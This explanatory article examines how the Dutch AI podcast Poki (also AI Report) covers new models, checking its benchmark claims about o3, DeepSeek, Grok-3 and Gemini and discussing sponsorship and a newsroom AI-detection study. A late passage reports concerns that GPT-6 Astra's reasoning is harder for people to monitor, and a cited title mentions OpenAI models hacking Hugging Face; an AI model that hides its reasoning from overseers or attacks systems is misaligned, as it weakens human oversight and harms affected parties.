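# How the Dutch podcast Poki presents AI progress and new models

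## The podcast, its hosts and its sources of income

Poki is a Dutch-language podcast that explains news about artificial intelligence (AI) to a general audience. Its hosts are Alexander Klöpping, an internet entrepreneur whom many Dutch viewers know from television, and Wietse Hage. They published the first episode in June 2023 and have released a new one most weeks since. Episodes are usually conversations of more than an hour about new models, the companies behind them and what people can do with them. The name is short for *Podcast over Kunstmatige Intelligentie*, "podcast about artificial intelligence". The podcast has also appeared as AI Report, the name of the newsletter the hosts make with two colleagues. It is unrelated to the games website Poki and the English-language podcasts called The AI Report.

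### The hosts

Klöpping, born in Oss in 1987, started an online company called The Gadget Company at sixteen. He became widely known as a technology expert on the talk show *De Wereld Draait Door*, where he demonstrated the iPad and Microsoft's Kinect and commented on WikiLeaks and privacy. Since 2024 he has appeared regularly as an AI expert on another talk show, *Eva*. Early in his television career he told the newspaper De Pers that he was no authority, and he has called his own expertise "relative".

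He also co-founded Blendle, which began selling single articles from Dutch newspapers and magazines in April 2014 and switched to subscriptions in 2019. The French news platform Cafeyn bought it in 2020, and Klöpping left in early 2021. Since 2016 he has hosted POM, a podcast on media and technology, with Ernst-Jan Pfauth, a co-founder of the journalism platform De Correspondent. In 2023 they set up a publishing house, and they announced its first title, Kashmir Hill's book on facial recognition, in the POM episode of 30 August, according to the episode notes on TuneIn. Poki, which was two months old at the time, has since come to work in much the same way, with the hosts selling their other products first to the free podcast's listeners.

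Much less public information is available about Hage, and his role on the programme is easier to establish than his career. In a review on the *AI Report* page of Rephonic, which sells data about podcasts, one listener described Klöpping as the ignorant interviewer and Hage as the expert. That is a single fan's account and not evidence that Hage has any training. Another reviewer, who also gave five stars, wrote that Klöpping had garbled the Dutch word for silicon and Hage the word for an electron microscope. This listener thought the hosts understood the digital world better than the physical one.

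Klöpping also gives his own views. After returning from Shenzhen in May 2026, he concluded that the city was no longer just a factory and now attracted research and development for everything connected with hardware. The show notes, the text published with each episode, describe this conclusion as uncomfortable. The *Alexander Klöpping* page on Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists a free personal newsletter in which he recounts a ride through China in a self-driving car and a talk with a technology investor.

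### Episodes and audience

According to Pod Engine, another commercial podcast directory, *Poki*'s first episode came out on 14 June 2023 and there were 132 by the end of May 2026, with an average length of an hour and twenty minutes. That is about one episode every eight days, so "weekly" is nearly right. Episodes may have become longer, since My Podcast Data gives an average of an hour and seven minutes on a page from when the podcast had 65 episodes, probably around the start of 2025. The podcast had 79 episodes in April 2025 and 119 in early February 2026. Reviewers on Rephonic repeatedly complain about the length. One listener gave two stars and promised to return if episodes went back to forty minutes, while another praised the depth and asked the hosts to keep it up.

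Klöpping and Hage have changed how they describe their programme. In the older description, which My Podcast Data preserves, they "philosophise and try to look into the future" while staying alert to the present. By 2026 they were promising to make AI understandable, keep listeners informed and translate big breakthroughs into practical applications. The newer description emphasises usefulness instead of philosophising, although the episode titles suggest that the hosts still philosophise on the show. Usefulness is also a selling point of the newsletter and its courses.

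In the spring of 2026, episode titles typically joined two or three subjects with plus signs. The 21 May episode combined a guest, the technology-policy writer Marietje Schaake, with the growing popularity of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and a comeback by Google. On 28 May the hosts asked whether everyone in the Netherlands should get free AI and reported that the pope was "an AI nerd". Episodes last about an hour and mix interviews, product news and politics.

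To follow the podcast, listeners need to know what frontier models and benchmarks are. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A benchmark score is evidence of how well a model performs those tasks, but not necessarily of how well it would perform a listener's own work.

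Early in 2026 the hosts discussed an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using software or the web, with little supervision. This agent, which the notes call MoldBot, runs on a person's computer around the clock, answers email and orders groceries. The notes describe the promise as both fascinating and frightening, and report that Hage and Klöpping had opposite reactions to it.

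Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at nearly all of it. Definitions of AGI differ, sometimes enough to shift a forecast by years. Listeners therefore learn little from a timeline claim, a statement about when AI will reach one of these thresholds, unless the speaker says which threshold they mean.

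Poki's audience size is hard to determine because the directories charge for listener numbers. Rephonic's page from early 2026 ranks it first among technology podcasts in the Netherlands on Apple's platform, 42nd among all Dutch podcasts, and tenth in technology in Belgium. At another time, Apple Podcasts' *Technologie* chart for Belgium had it seventh, two places below the local programme Tech45. Chart positions change and don't measure audience size, but these show that Poki is a leading Dutch-language technology podcast. Its ratings (4.5 out of 5 from 468 people on Rephonic, 4.8 from 175 on Pod Engine) come from self-selected listeners.

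In January 2026 the hosts celebrated the newsletter's 50,000th subscriber, but in the notes they did not separate paying subscribers from free ones.

### From Poki to AI Report

The names Poki and AI Report have overlapped in use, and directory pages don't show when one replaced the other. Rephonic listed the podcast as AI Report in early 2026, while Pod Engine still listed it as Poki months later. DEPT, the podcast's main sponsor, uses both names.

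The newsletter has always been more than a summary of the podcast. Reletter's *AI Report* page shows it in late 2024, when it ran on Substack, a platform for sending newsletters and collecting subscriptions. The newsletter had 49 issues, some free and some for paying readers, and the four most recent were all labelled "Paid". They mixed news with instruction. One covered Donald Trump's election victory and its meaning for AI, as well as three tools for making images. Klöpping and Hage wrote the newsletter with Pfauth and Xiang Yu Yeung, a filmmaker who edits AI Report.

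By September 2026 the newsletter had moved to its own site, aireport.nl, where a link marked "old billing (Substack)" still serves earlier subscribers. It was also publishing its own reporting. For *Een op de vijf Nederlandse opiniestukken is AI* ("One in five Dutch opinion pieces is AI"; Yeung, 2026), the four colleagues ran a month of submitted opinion articles from five newspapers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, and then put the results to writers and the papers' editors-in-chief. None of the writers they spoke to denied using AI. Pieter Klok, the editor of *de Volkskrant*, said the scale had surprised his paper, which had told every contributor by email that they could use AI at most as a spelling checker.

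This is journalism about a downside of AI, and it counts against describing the enterprise as uncritical promotion. The same issue also includes advice on making a text sound like its author again instead of like a chatbot.

### Who pays

Klöpping and Hage earn money from advertisers and from their audience. Klöpping also works as a speaker and consultant, which gives him another professional interest in people wanting AI explained.

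DEPT is a digital agency that started in the Netherlands and says it has more than 4,000 staff. It designs and builds software and marketing for companies and now sells help with adopting AI. Klöpping and Hage announced the sponsorship in an episode with DEPT's chief executive as a guest. The episode notes name OpenAI, Google and Meta as companies DEPT had worked for. DEPT's page about the partnership also mentions Google, along with Netflix, eBay and the financial firm Moody's.

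DEPT says that as a sponsor it gets a weekly one-minute "podcast intermezzo", presented by two of its executives, Lucas Nutbey, who works on experience and engineering, and Marjan Straathof, who runs marketing. DEPT calls them "hosts" and promises that Straathof "asks the hard questions". The segment is a small part of an eighty-minute episode, but this wording makes an advertisement sound like journalism. DEPT's page ends by urging companies not to wait and to get in touch. The agency earns fees from AI projects, so it benefits when managers feel they are falling behind.

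The arrangement creates an indirect conflict of interest, because when the hosts judge a new model from Google or OpenAI, they are judging a company that has been a customer of their sponsor. Having the sponsor's chief executive as a guest also brings the advertiser into the editorial part of the programme, at least for that episode. None of this proves that DEPT sees scripts, chooses subjects or has ever asked for more favourable reviews. Evidence of influence would have to come from the coverage, such as gentler treatment of DEPT's clients than of their rivals for comparable products, or a change of tone after the deal began. A title about Google's comeback isn't evidence either way, since it may accurately describe how Google was doing at the time.

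The newsletter's courses, if anything, suggest that the programme was not protecting its sponsor's customers. Of the twelve masterclasses (online lessons in using AI tools) that aireport.nl listed in September 2026, at least five concern products of Anthropic, which is not among the clients that DEPT or the episode notes name. The first teaches readers how to switch to Claude from ChatGPT, which is made by a former client of DEPT.

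The income from readers deserves at least as much suspicion as the sponsorship. In February 2026 the notes to an episode about two rival model launches opened with an invitation to a masterclass and a link to the newsletter's subscription page, ahead of the news. A few weeks earlier, in notes marking their 50,000th subscriber, the hosts called the growth curve "a perfect thermometer for the AI hype" and observed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had dominated the statistics since December. They deserve credit for their candour, but the pattern they describe gives them a reason to be enthusiastic even without a sponsor. When a tool causes excitement, subscriptions rise, and the hosts can sell the new subscribers a course on it. They also have some reasons for restraint, since they offer a lesson on using AI without letting data leave one's own computer, and a subscriber who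 buys a disappointing tool on their advice can cancel.

The hosts have published little on the most obvious web pages about how they handle these commercial interests. The aireport.nl menu has links to courses, billing and a contact form, but not to an editorial code, and DEPT's page has no statement about the independence of the podcast it sponsors. Klöpping and Hage may well have addressed the subject on air.

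### Titles, notes and speech

At an ordinary speaking pace, an eighty-minute episode runs to about 12,000 words. Its title has perhaps fifteen, and its notes run to a few paragraphs, which directories often cut short. Titles and notes are good evidence of what the makers chose to emphasize and how they wanted to promote the episode, but poor evidence of what either host believes, because they may omit a doubt that takes ten minutes to develop on air.

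The headline of the newsletter's study of opinion pages states flatly that one in five Dutch opinion pieces is AI. It gives the subject and rough size of the finding but omits the uncertainty and *De Volkskrant*'s much higher rate. In the article, Yeung and colleagues report that Pangram labelled 49 submitted pieces, or 19.4 percent, as AI-generated. *De Volkskrant* accounted for 32 of those, out of 111 it had published. The rate at the other four papers together works out to about 12 percent. Klok also told them that detection software was "far from flawless" in both its positive and negative results. Episode titles need the same careful reading. "Anthropic: the last invention comes in 2028", from 7 May 2026, attributes a forecast to a company without quoting the forecast or giving the hosts' opinion of it.

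Third-party summaries are even weaker sources. Pod Engine's English description of the 28 May episode turns the title into a sentence that attributes the action to Klöpping alone, and it looks machine-written. The same page lists the podcast as "updated daily" in one place and every eight days in another. Its list of recent guests includes Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, but gives no date or episode for him, so readers cannot tell whether the hosts interviewed him or played and discussed a recording. Transcripts are a better record. Pod Engine advertises them for 107 of the 132 episodes and Rephonic also offers them, but important wording still needs checking against the audio.

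## How Poki reports new models, from o3 to the releases of 2026

Developers usually launch a model with a table of benchmark scores, so Poki's claims about new models are among the easiest to check. The results the hosts reported for the releases of late 2024 and early 2025 were mostly real, but when promoting them the hosts tended to omit the conditions, such as the budget used to reach a score or the costs excluded from a total.

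### o3 and the intelligence test

Klöpping and Hage promoted episode S03E18 with the news that OpenAI's o3 had beaten people for the first time on crucial intelligence tests. OpenAI had announced o3, a reasoning model, on 20 December 2024. The model works through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering and does better when it has more computing time for them.

They almost certainly meant ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the French programmer François Chollet devised in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how well a system learns something unfamiliar rather than how much it has memorised. The phrase "for the first time" fits other tests badly. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI had already reported that an earlier model, o1, outscored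 experts with doctorates on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two scores for o3 on 100 puzzles that it keeps off the internet. The model solved 75.7 percent on a limited budget and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. The cheaper run cost about $20 a puzzle, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. OpenAI asked ARC Prize not to publish the price of the larger run, but if cost rises in proportion to computing, that run cost around $3,400 a puzzle, or about $340,000 for the set.

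Whether o3 beat people depends on which people it is compared with. At OpenAI's launch, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said human performance was comparable to a score of 85 percent, which o3 passed only on the expensive run. Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University had given Chollet's public puzzles to more than 1,700 people online. These volunteers averaged 76 percent on the easier set and 64 percent on the harder one, but nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one of them. The comparison is rough because o3's score came from different puzzles. It supports the claim that o3 did better than an average volunteer, but not that it had overtaken people in general.

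The hosts' claim was also about a model that the public couldn't use. When a listener asked Nathan Labenz about o3 on *AI AMA*, an episode of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution from the same weeks, he first pointed out that "nobody has seen the model yet." OpenAI had trained the tested version on three-quarters of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version from the one behind the December headline. On the easier set of puzzles, ARC Prize measured the released version at 41 percent on its low setting and 53 percent on medium, well below the human average.

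Cost was simple enough to mention in an episode description. In the one for *o3*, an episode of the AI Explained podcast, Philip promised listeners "the costs OpenAI didn't want us to know". He also argued that o3 mattered less for beating one benchmark than for showing a reusable technique that could beat almost any benchmark. That argument has held up better than the comparison with people, as the later history of ARC-AGI shows.

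### DeepSeek and the 6 million dollars

In S03E20 the hosts reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built a rival for only $6 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of work by H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with American export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this came to $5.576 million. Nearly all of it, $5.328 million, went to pre-training, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Teaching it to handle longer texts cost $238,000, and the final training that makes a model useful as an assistant cost $10,000.

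The hosts rounded correctly, but the figure is the price of one successful training run at rental rates. In the same passage, DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and its experiments with designs and data. The figure also omits salaries, chip purchases and the cost of running the model for users. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had invested about $1.6 billion in servers.

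The 6 million figure is still reasonable to use when it is compared with the cost of another single training run. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that January that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that measure, DeepSeek's model was several times cheaper than an American competitor's. Amodei, who had an obvious interest in playing down the achievement, thought this was roughly in line with how fast training costs were already falling. A listener who instead compared the 6 million with the billions that OpenAI was raising would have seen a gap of more than a thousand times.

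The sum is also for V3, while most of the excitement was about R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released on 20 January 2025. The difference turned out to matter little, since DeepSeek later put the extra cost of R1 at $294,000.

On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, because investors feared that developers would need fewer of its chips. Klöpping and Hage presented their next episode, S03E21, under the word DEEPSEEKPANIEK ("DeepSeek panic"). The word described the stock market fairly but left open whether the panic was justified. The costs missing from the previous week's claim matter to that question, because an investor who believes that a frontier model costs 6 million dollars will expect a much smaller market for chips than one who has read what DeepSeek left out.

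In one episode of his podcast, Lex Fridman and his guests spent 26 minutes on the low cost of training and later another 13 on why DeepSeek was so cheap, according to the chapter list in Speak AI's *#459*. Other chapters covered a "cold war with China" and who would win the race to AGI, so the Dutch hosts were not alone in treating the release as a contest. In the summer of 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, prompted talk of a second "DeepSeek moment", which the Washington think tank CSIS discussed in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face, Kimi K3's "DeepSeek Moment"*.

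### Grok-3 and its chosen opponents

Three weeks after the panic about chips, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3, which suggested that more chips still helped. It used 200,000 Nvidia H100s, twice as many as Meta used for Llama 4, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In *Grok 3, The Nvidia Shortcut, Competitive Implications*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2025) wrote that the model "appears to be state of the art" and took this as evidence of Nvidia's power.

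Poki reported that Grok-3 surpassed GPT-4 and Claude on important benchmarks. xAI's launch page supports this for the models xAI chose to compare. On GPQA, the science test, Grok-3 without extended reasoning scored 75.4 percent, against 65.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53.6 for GPT-4o. By shortening GPT-4o to GPT-4, the hosts understated the result, since GPT-4o was newer than the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

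A more serious omission is that GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's best model for this kind of question, because OpenAI also had reasoning models. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, xAI reported 93 percent for the reasoning version of Grok-3, using the most common of 64 answers to each question. For OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high, the same chart showed a score obtained without this method. When each model had one attempt per question, o3-mini-high scored higher. OpenAI staff complained about the comparison, and Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts.

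"Important benchmarks" is a better phrase than "all benchmarks" because it implies a selection, but listeners can't tell from it that xAI, whose model won, made that selection. The claim was also soon out of date, because a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the successor to the Claude model in xAI's chart.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the test that people still won

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and Poki covered it two days later. The podcast directory Podric lists the episode on its AI Report page as "The future of work + ChatGPT's image revolution + Google's surprising comeback". When presenting the episode, the hosts told listeners that the model dominated all benchmarks.

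Google's own figures show that Gemini did not lead on every benchmark. Its launch table had Gemini ahead on GPQA and, narrowly, on AIME 2025, and the company could fairly call it the leading model for reasoning. But the same table showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by 70.3 percent to 63.8. Grok-3 scored higher on a set of programming problems, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at recalling facts. This is the only claim considered here that the developer's own launch document flatly contradicts, and the word "most" would have supplied the missing qualification.

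The same episode included a counterexample, ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize had released on 24 March. The hosts correctly described it as a test on which people still outperformed AI models. ARC Prize had tried the puzzles on more than 400 people and kept only the puzzles that at least two of them had solved within two attempts. The average participant solved 60 percent, while the leading models scored in the low single digits.

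The puzzles use the same coloured grids as before, but the rules take more steps to work out. In one kind, the top of the grid holds a key, for instance a red shape with one hole, a blue shape with two and a green shape with three. Grey shapes with various outlines appear below it. The solver has to realise that each grey shape takes the colour of the key shape with the same number of holes, whatever its outline. Nobody explains the rule, and the key can change from grid to grid. Most adults see the rule after two examples. The models of early 2025 could describe the shapes but usually failed to treat the key as a set of instructions.

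People no longer outperform AI on ARC-AGI-2. In February 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model that spends extra time reasoning, scored 84.6 percent, well above the average participant. In March ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, and the leading models of that month scored below 1 percent. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September, scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, considered this the most impressive result of the launch. The hosts' statement of March 2025 was true for less than a year, and the equivalent statement about ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months. A weekly programme can't avoid this, but listeners to old episodes should take any claim that AI still can't do something as describing the time of recording.

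A month after the Gemini episode, the hosts described Google's position more carefully. The title of their 24 April 2025 episode included the phrase "Google occupies the Pareto frontier". On a chart of quality against price, the Pareto frontier, a term from economics, is the line of models for which no rival is both better and cheaper. With this term the hosts took price into account, which they had not done in their claim about o3.

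### Codex and a second comeback

On 21 May 2026, in the week of Google's annual developer conference, the hosts discussed another Google comeback along with "the vibe shift to Codex". According to Pod Engine's one-line English summary, Klöpping builds a website with Claude during the episode, but the summary is too unreliable to use as evidence.

The "vibe shift" in the title is a claim about mood, which no benchmark can confirm or refute, so it is a weaker claim than "dominates all benchmarks" was. The shift was at least news by the hosts' own account, because in January they had watched Claude Code drive their newsletter's growth. In February, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day. In its digest of that month's news, the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) included an estimate that Claude Code was writing 4 percent of the code changes on GitHub,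 the largest site for sharing software, and noted that OpenAI had used its Super Bowl advertisement for Codex instead of ChatGPT. A shift by May is plausible, but it didn't show much in what the newsletter taught. On the course menu beside Yeung and colleagues' September article, one lesson explains how Codex differs from ChatGPT, and several are about Claude.

Poki reported two Google comebacks, fourteen months apart, and business journalists told the same story in between. In December 2025, five months before Poki's second report, *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) described an eight-week "code red" at OpenAI to fend off "a resurgent Google". Google may well have fallen behind and recovered more than once, since the lead often changed hands. But a company that keeps coming back is probably just one of the leaders, and an episode title is too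 short to explain that.

Klöpping and Hage compared every one of these releases with a competitor or with people. They measured o3 against people, and said that DeepSeek had built "a rival", that Grok-3 surpassed two named competitors and that Gemini dominated the field. In May 2026 they said that users were moving to Codex while Google recovered lost ground. Such comparisons are less common across the programme as a whole. Of the six titles that Podric lists between 20 March and 1 May 2025, two describe Google's standing against its competitors and a third groups new models by country, as "more open-source models from China". The other three concern topics such as WhatsApp, cars and wearable devices.

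Reporting releases as a race makes sense, because the companies do compete and choose launch dates with each other in mind, and a listener who pays for only one subscription wants to know who is ahead. But the answer soon goes out of date. Someone who acted on each of these claims in turn would have moved from OpenAI to DeepSeek, then to xAI and then to Google between Christmas 2024 and the end of March 2025. A listener following the race could also easily miss that all four companies were improving in much the same way over those months, largely by training models to reason at length.

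### GPT-6 Astra

Poki's treatment of the autumn 2026 models is harder to trace. The newsletter on Dutch opinion pages came out on 1 September, two days before OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, so it cannot show how the hosts covered that model. Readers can still judge what the hosts told their audience about it against the launch material and the first outside reactions.

On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model the most intelligent and best aligned in the world, "aligned" meaning that it does what its makers and users intend. Besides the ARC-AGI-3 result, the company reported 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A headline that AI beats all the tests would be much closer to the truth for Astra than it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison still presented the launch as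 a race, calling Astra OpenAI's competitor to Anthropic's Claude Fable and pointing out that both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. He also told his readers that he hadn't tried Astra yet, because OpenAI was giving access to a limited set of organisations first.

Astra scores highly, but a listener deciding whether to let it work unsupervised needs to know how well people can monitor and explain its behaviour more than where it ranks. In *Neues ChatGPT-Modell vorgestellt* (Lauscher, Holz and colleagues, 2026), a collection of reactions from the Science Media Center Germany, researchers considered Astra powerful, with consequences for cybersecurity, but hard to assess because OpenAI had not published the details. The centre's summary adds that people appear to have more difficulty monitoring how Astra reaches its answers than they had with earlier models.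 In *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, the linguist Pablo Haya Coll ranked Astra first in controlled evaluations but warned that OpenAI's new alignment techniques may make its behaviour harder to explain.

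## Trying AI tools for the listener

Anyone with the right subscription can repeat what Klöpping and Hage did with a tool, while few listeners can check a benchmark score. The hosts got access to ChatGPT's new voice mode before its normal release and published a bonus episode generated by Google's software, and Hage described making his own apps. They have also praised tools in titles and notes without making clear there whether they had tried them, so such praise is a recommendation rather than a test result.

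### Voice and audio

In S03E04 the hosts used a workaround to reach ChatGPT's advanced voice mode. OpenAI had opened it to paying subscribers in September 2024, but those in the European Union got it about a month later. In the older voice mode, one model turned the user's speech into text, a second wrote a reply and a third read it aloud. This took an average of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, and the first step removed the user's tone of voice. GPT-4o takes in and produces sound directly. According to OpenAI, it responds in about a third of a second on average, and users can interrupt it.

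A podcast is a good place to demonstrate this because listeners can hear the delay and intonation for themselves, though they learn much less about whether the answers are right.

Google's NotebookLM answers questions about documents that a user uploads. Since September 2024 it can also turn them into a conversation between two synthetic presenters, and the hosts used it to make their bonus episode explaining the EU AI Act. The demonstration is unusually open because listeners hear the tool's whole output and can check it against the public text of the law. They can check, for instance, whether the presenters correctly give the highest fine, which is 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is more. But people who want a podcast to explain a law with 113 articles are unlikely to look up Article 99, which sets the fines, so a mistake in a fluent conversation could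 easily go unnoticed.

The hosts returned to NotebookLM on 1 May 2025, when it could now generate its synthetic conversations in Dutch, according to a title on Podric's AI Report page. Google had extended the feature from English to more than fifty languages two days earlier.

### Images and music

The hosts called ChatGPT's new image generator a "revolution" in the title of their 27 March 2025 episode, two days after OpenAI released it. ChatGPT had previously passed image requests to a separate model, DALL-E 3. With the update, GPT-4o made the picture itself, so users could ask for changes in the same conversation and get readable text on a poster. "Revolution" was a fair word for the public's response, since OpenAI counted more than 700 million images in the first week. The title doesn't show whether either host had made an image with the tool. OpenAI also listed faults that a few good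 pictures would not reveal, such as trouble with more than about twenty objects in one image.

In S03E12 the hosts said that AI music was "now really good". That is a matter of taste, which listeners can judge by ear. It is easier to measure whether people can tell AI music from human music. In a survey that the streaming service Deezer published in November 2025, 97 percent of 9,000 people in eight countries, including the Netherlands, could not tell the difference. Deezer was promoting its own AI music detector, so it had an interest in a striking number. The survey also came a year after the episode, when music generators had improved, so it supports the hosts' verdict in hindsight but doesn't show that it was right at the time.

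### Deep Research and a favourite model

OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025. The user asks a question, and the agent searches the web for five to thirty minutes, adjusts its plan based on what it finds and writes a report with citations. At first it was available only with ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, and Klöpping and Hage judged it worth the money. Weeks later OpenAI added it to the $20 subscription, which they also welcomed.

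Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could request 100 reports a month at launch, and subscribers to the $20 plan got 10. For someone who wanted nothing else from ChatGPT, a report cost $2 on either plan. The cheaper plan suited people who needed two reports a week, and it let curious people try the tool without spending $200.

Whether the expensive plan was worth it depends on how much time the reports save over writing them by hand, after subtracting the time needed to check them. OpenAI warned at launch that the agent could mistake rumours for authoritative information and often failed to convey how uncertain its claims were. The two hosts make a weekly programme about AI news, so they have more use for a tool that summarises the web than most of their listeners do.

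The podcasters Sean Leahy and Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University also tried Deep Research that month and were less satisfied. In Modem Futura's *Artisanal Intellectual* (2025), they discussed the frustrations and exciting possibilities of using AI tools in academic work, and suggested "much needed improvement". The two verdicts are compatible, because academics have to answer for every citation and may need a more reliable report for a publication than podcasters need to prepare a conversation.

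Later that February the hosts introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an upgrade of "our favourite" language model. The phrase is useful to listeners because it reveals the hosts' preference and suggests they had used the model for longer than a launch-day trial, although that experience was with the older version. The new model could answer immediately or reason at length first, for the same price per token. Within weeks many programmers were complaining that it changed far more of their code than they had asked it to, a problem that takes some days of work to notice.

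### Agents and Copilot

Dutch listeners first needed to know that Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, was available only to Pro subscribers in the United States. Operator worked from screenshots of a web browser, clicking and typing as a person would, and handed control back to the user for passwords and payments. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, OpenAI reported a success rate of 38 percent, compared with 72 percent for people. Even a genuine recording of Operator booking a table would have given listeners the wrong idea of how often it succeeded. Klöpping and Hage had got around a European delay before, but their coverage of Operator does not show that they did so again.

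The agent that divided the hosts early in 2026 was Moltbot, spelled "MoldBot" in the show notes. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, soon renamed it OpenClaw. The next episode was about MoltBook, a social network for such agents. In the notes on Rephonic, the hosts report that one and a half million bots had posted there in a week while their "humans" slept. That was roughly the number of registered accounts. Researchers at the security company Wiz got into the site's unprotected database and found about 17,000 people behind the accounts, an average of almost ninety agents each. They also found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. People watching MoltBook could not tell how much the agents had done unprompted.

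In an episode title dated 7 May 2026 and listed by Pod Engine, the hosts asked whether Microsoft Copilot had "suddenly become good". The question implies that it hadn't been good before, and British government trials of the version built into Word, Excel and other office programs partly support that. About 20,000 civil servants used it in the last three months of 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own staff's use over the same period and found that most of them liked it, but found no evidence that they had become more productive. In the spreadsheet tasks the department observed, people with Copilot were slower and less accurate than people without it.

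Neither result applies to the 2026 version of Copilot, to which Microsoft had added Anthropic's models. But the results do show that user satisfaction is weak evidence on the hosts' question. By September, Yeung and colleagues were offering a masterclass on getting the most out of Copilot. The hosts may have decided that Copilot had become good, or many of their subscribers may have employers that allow no other AI tool.

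### Building software

Hage told listeners in S03E12 how he had made apps with AI. Four months later, on 20 March 2025, the hosts made a stronger claim in a title, "Can't program? Thanks to AI a good idea is enough". Hage's apps are some evidence for this, but weaker evidence if he already knew how to program. By then, the claim was roughly true for small tools used by one person.

It was much less true of an app with other users, whose data the maker has to protect. In the spring of 2025, two employees of Replit, a company that sells tools for building apps, examined 1,645 apps that people had made with its competitor Lovable. They found 170 that let outsiders read users' personal data. Replit had a commercial reason to look, but a flaw in about one in ten apps is serious. All 170 could have looked finished in a demonstration.

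The newsletter's masterclasses now cover more than having a good idea. The lesson on moving from ChatGPT to Claude is followed by one on Claude Code for beginners. Claude Code works directly on the files on a user's computer and can run the programs it writes. Later lessons cover skills (written instructions that the model loads when a task calls for them) and subagents (separate copies of the model that each take on part of a job). One lesson covers sharing an app with friends, and another covers letting those friends log in, the step where the Lovable apps tended to go wrong. A three-part course on building a personal knowledge system ends with a session called "chief of staff".

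Following such a lesson teaches a subscriber more than hearing a host describe a success, because the subscriber also runs into the errors. The lesson on switching differs because it assumes that switching is a good idea.

By May 2026, the leading models could easily build a simple website. If Klöpping did build a website with Claude on air that month, the demonstration would mainly have shown how few instructions the job takes.

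### The opinion-page test, step by step

The team documented its test of Dutch opinion pages more fully than any of these trials. The American investor Stanley Druckenmiller had admitted using AI for an article in *The Wall Street Journal* after readers recognised phrases typical of Claude. The news site Semafor then ran the opinion pages of three American newspapers through Pangram. A week later Yeung and colleagues published the same test for submitted pieces that appeared in *de Volkskrant*, *NRC*, *Trouw*, *Het Parool* and *Het Financieele Dagblad* between 27 July and 27 August 2026.

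Pangram is an AI model trained on human texts paired with machine-written ones on the same subjects, so that it learned how their styles differ. It labelled about a fifth of the roughly 250 Dutch pieces as AI-generated. At *de Volkskrant*, it labelled 57 out of 111 pieces, more than half, as either AI-generated or partly AI-written.

False positives can explain only a few of the flagged articles. Pangram's makers advertise a false positive rate of one in 10,000 texts. Even if the rate for Dutch newspaper prose were a hundred times higher, 250 human-written articles would produce only two or three wrong labels. None of the writers the team asked denied using AI, but this only checks the positive results. Nobody asked the writers of the other 200 articles, so the true share could be higher.

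The label is harder to interpret. Nearly all the writers said that the ideas and arguments were their own and that a language model had made the sentences clearer or more concise. Pangram analyses wording, which doesn't show who had the ideas. The newspapers also have different rules, so an article with the same label could be acceptable at one paper and break the rules at another. *NRC* requires authors to write every sentence themselves, while *Trouw* allows correction and translation. Perry Feenstra, the editor-in-chief of *Het Financieele Dagblad*, felt uncomfortable about AI text but on reflection didn't see much of a problem, because expert editors weigh every piece.

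The weakest part of the article is its comparison with the United States. Yeung and colleagues call the Dutch rate six times higher than the 3.2 percent Semafor found there. They counted submitted pieces, and the comparison is fair only if Semafor did the same, because columns by a newspaper's own staff would lower the American figure. A detector can still give a good estimate for a few hundred articles, but an editor needs more than its label before accusing one author.

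### Demonstrations and measurements

With 250 articles, the team could estimate a rate. A host who tries a tool once on air can show that a task is possible and what the tool is like to use, which is often what a listener wants to know first. But one success is compatible with almost any failure rate. If a tool fails half the time, a host who makes three attempts will succeed at least once seven times out of eight.

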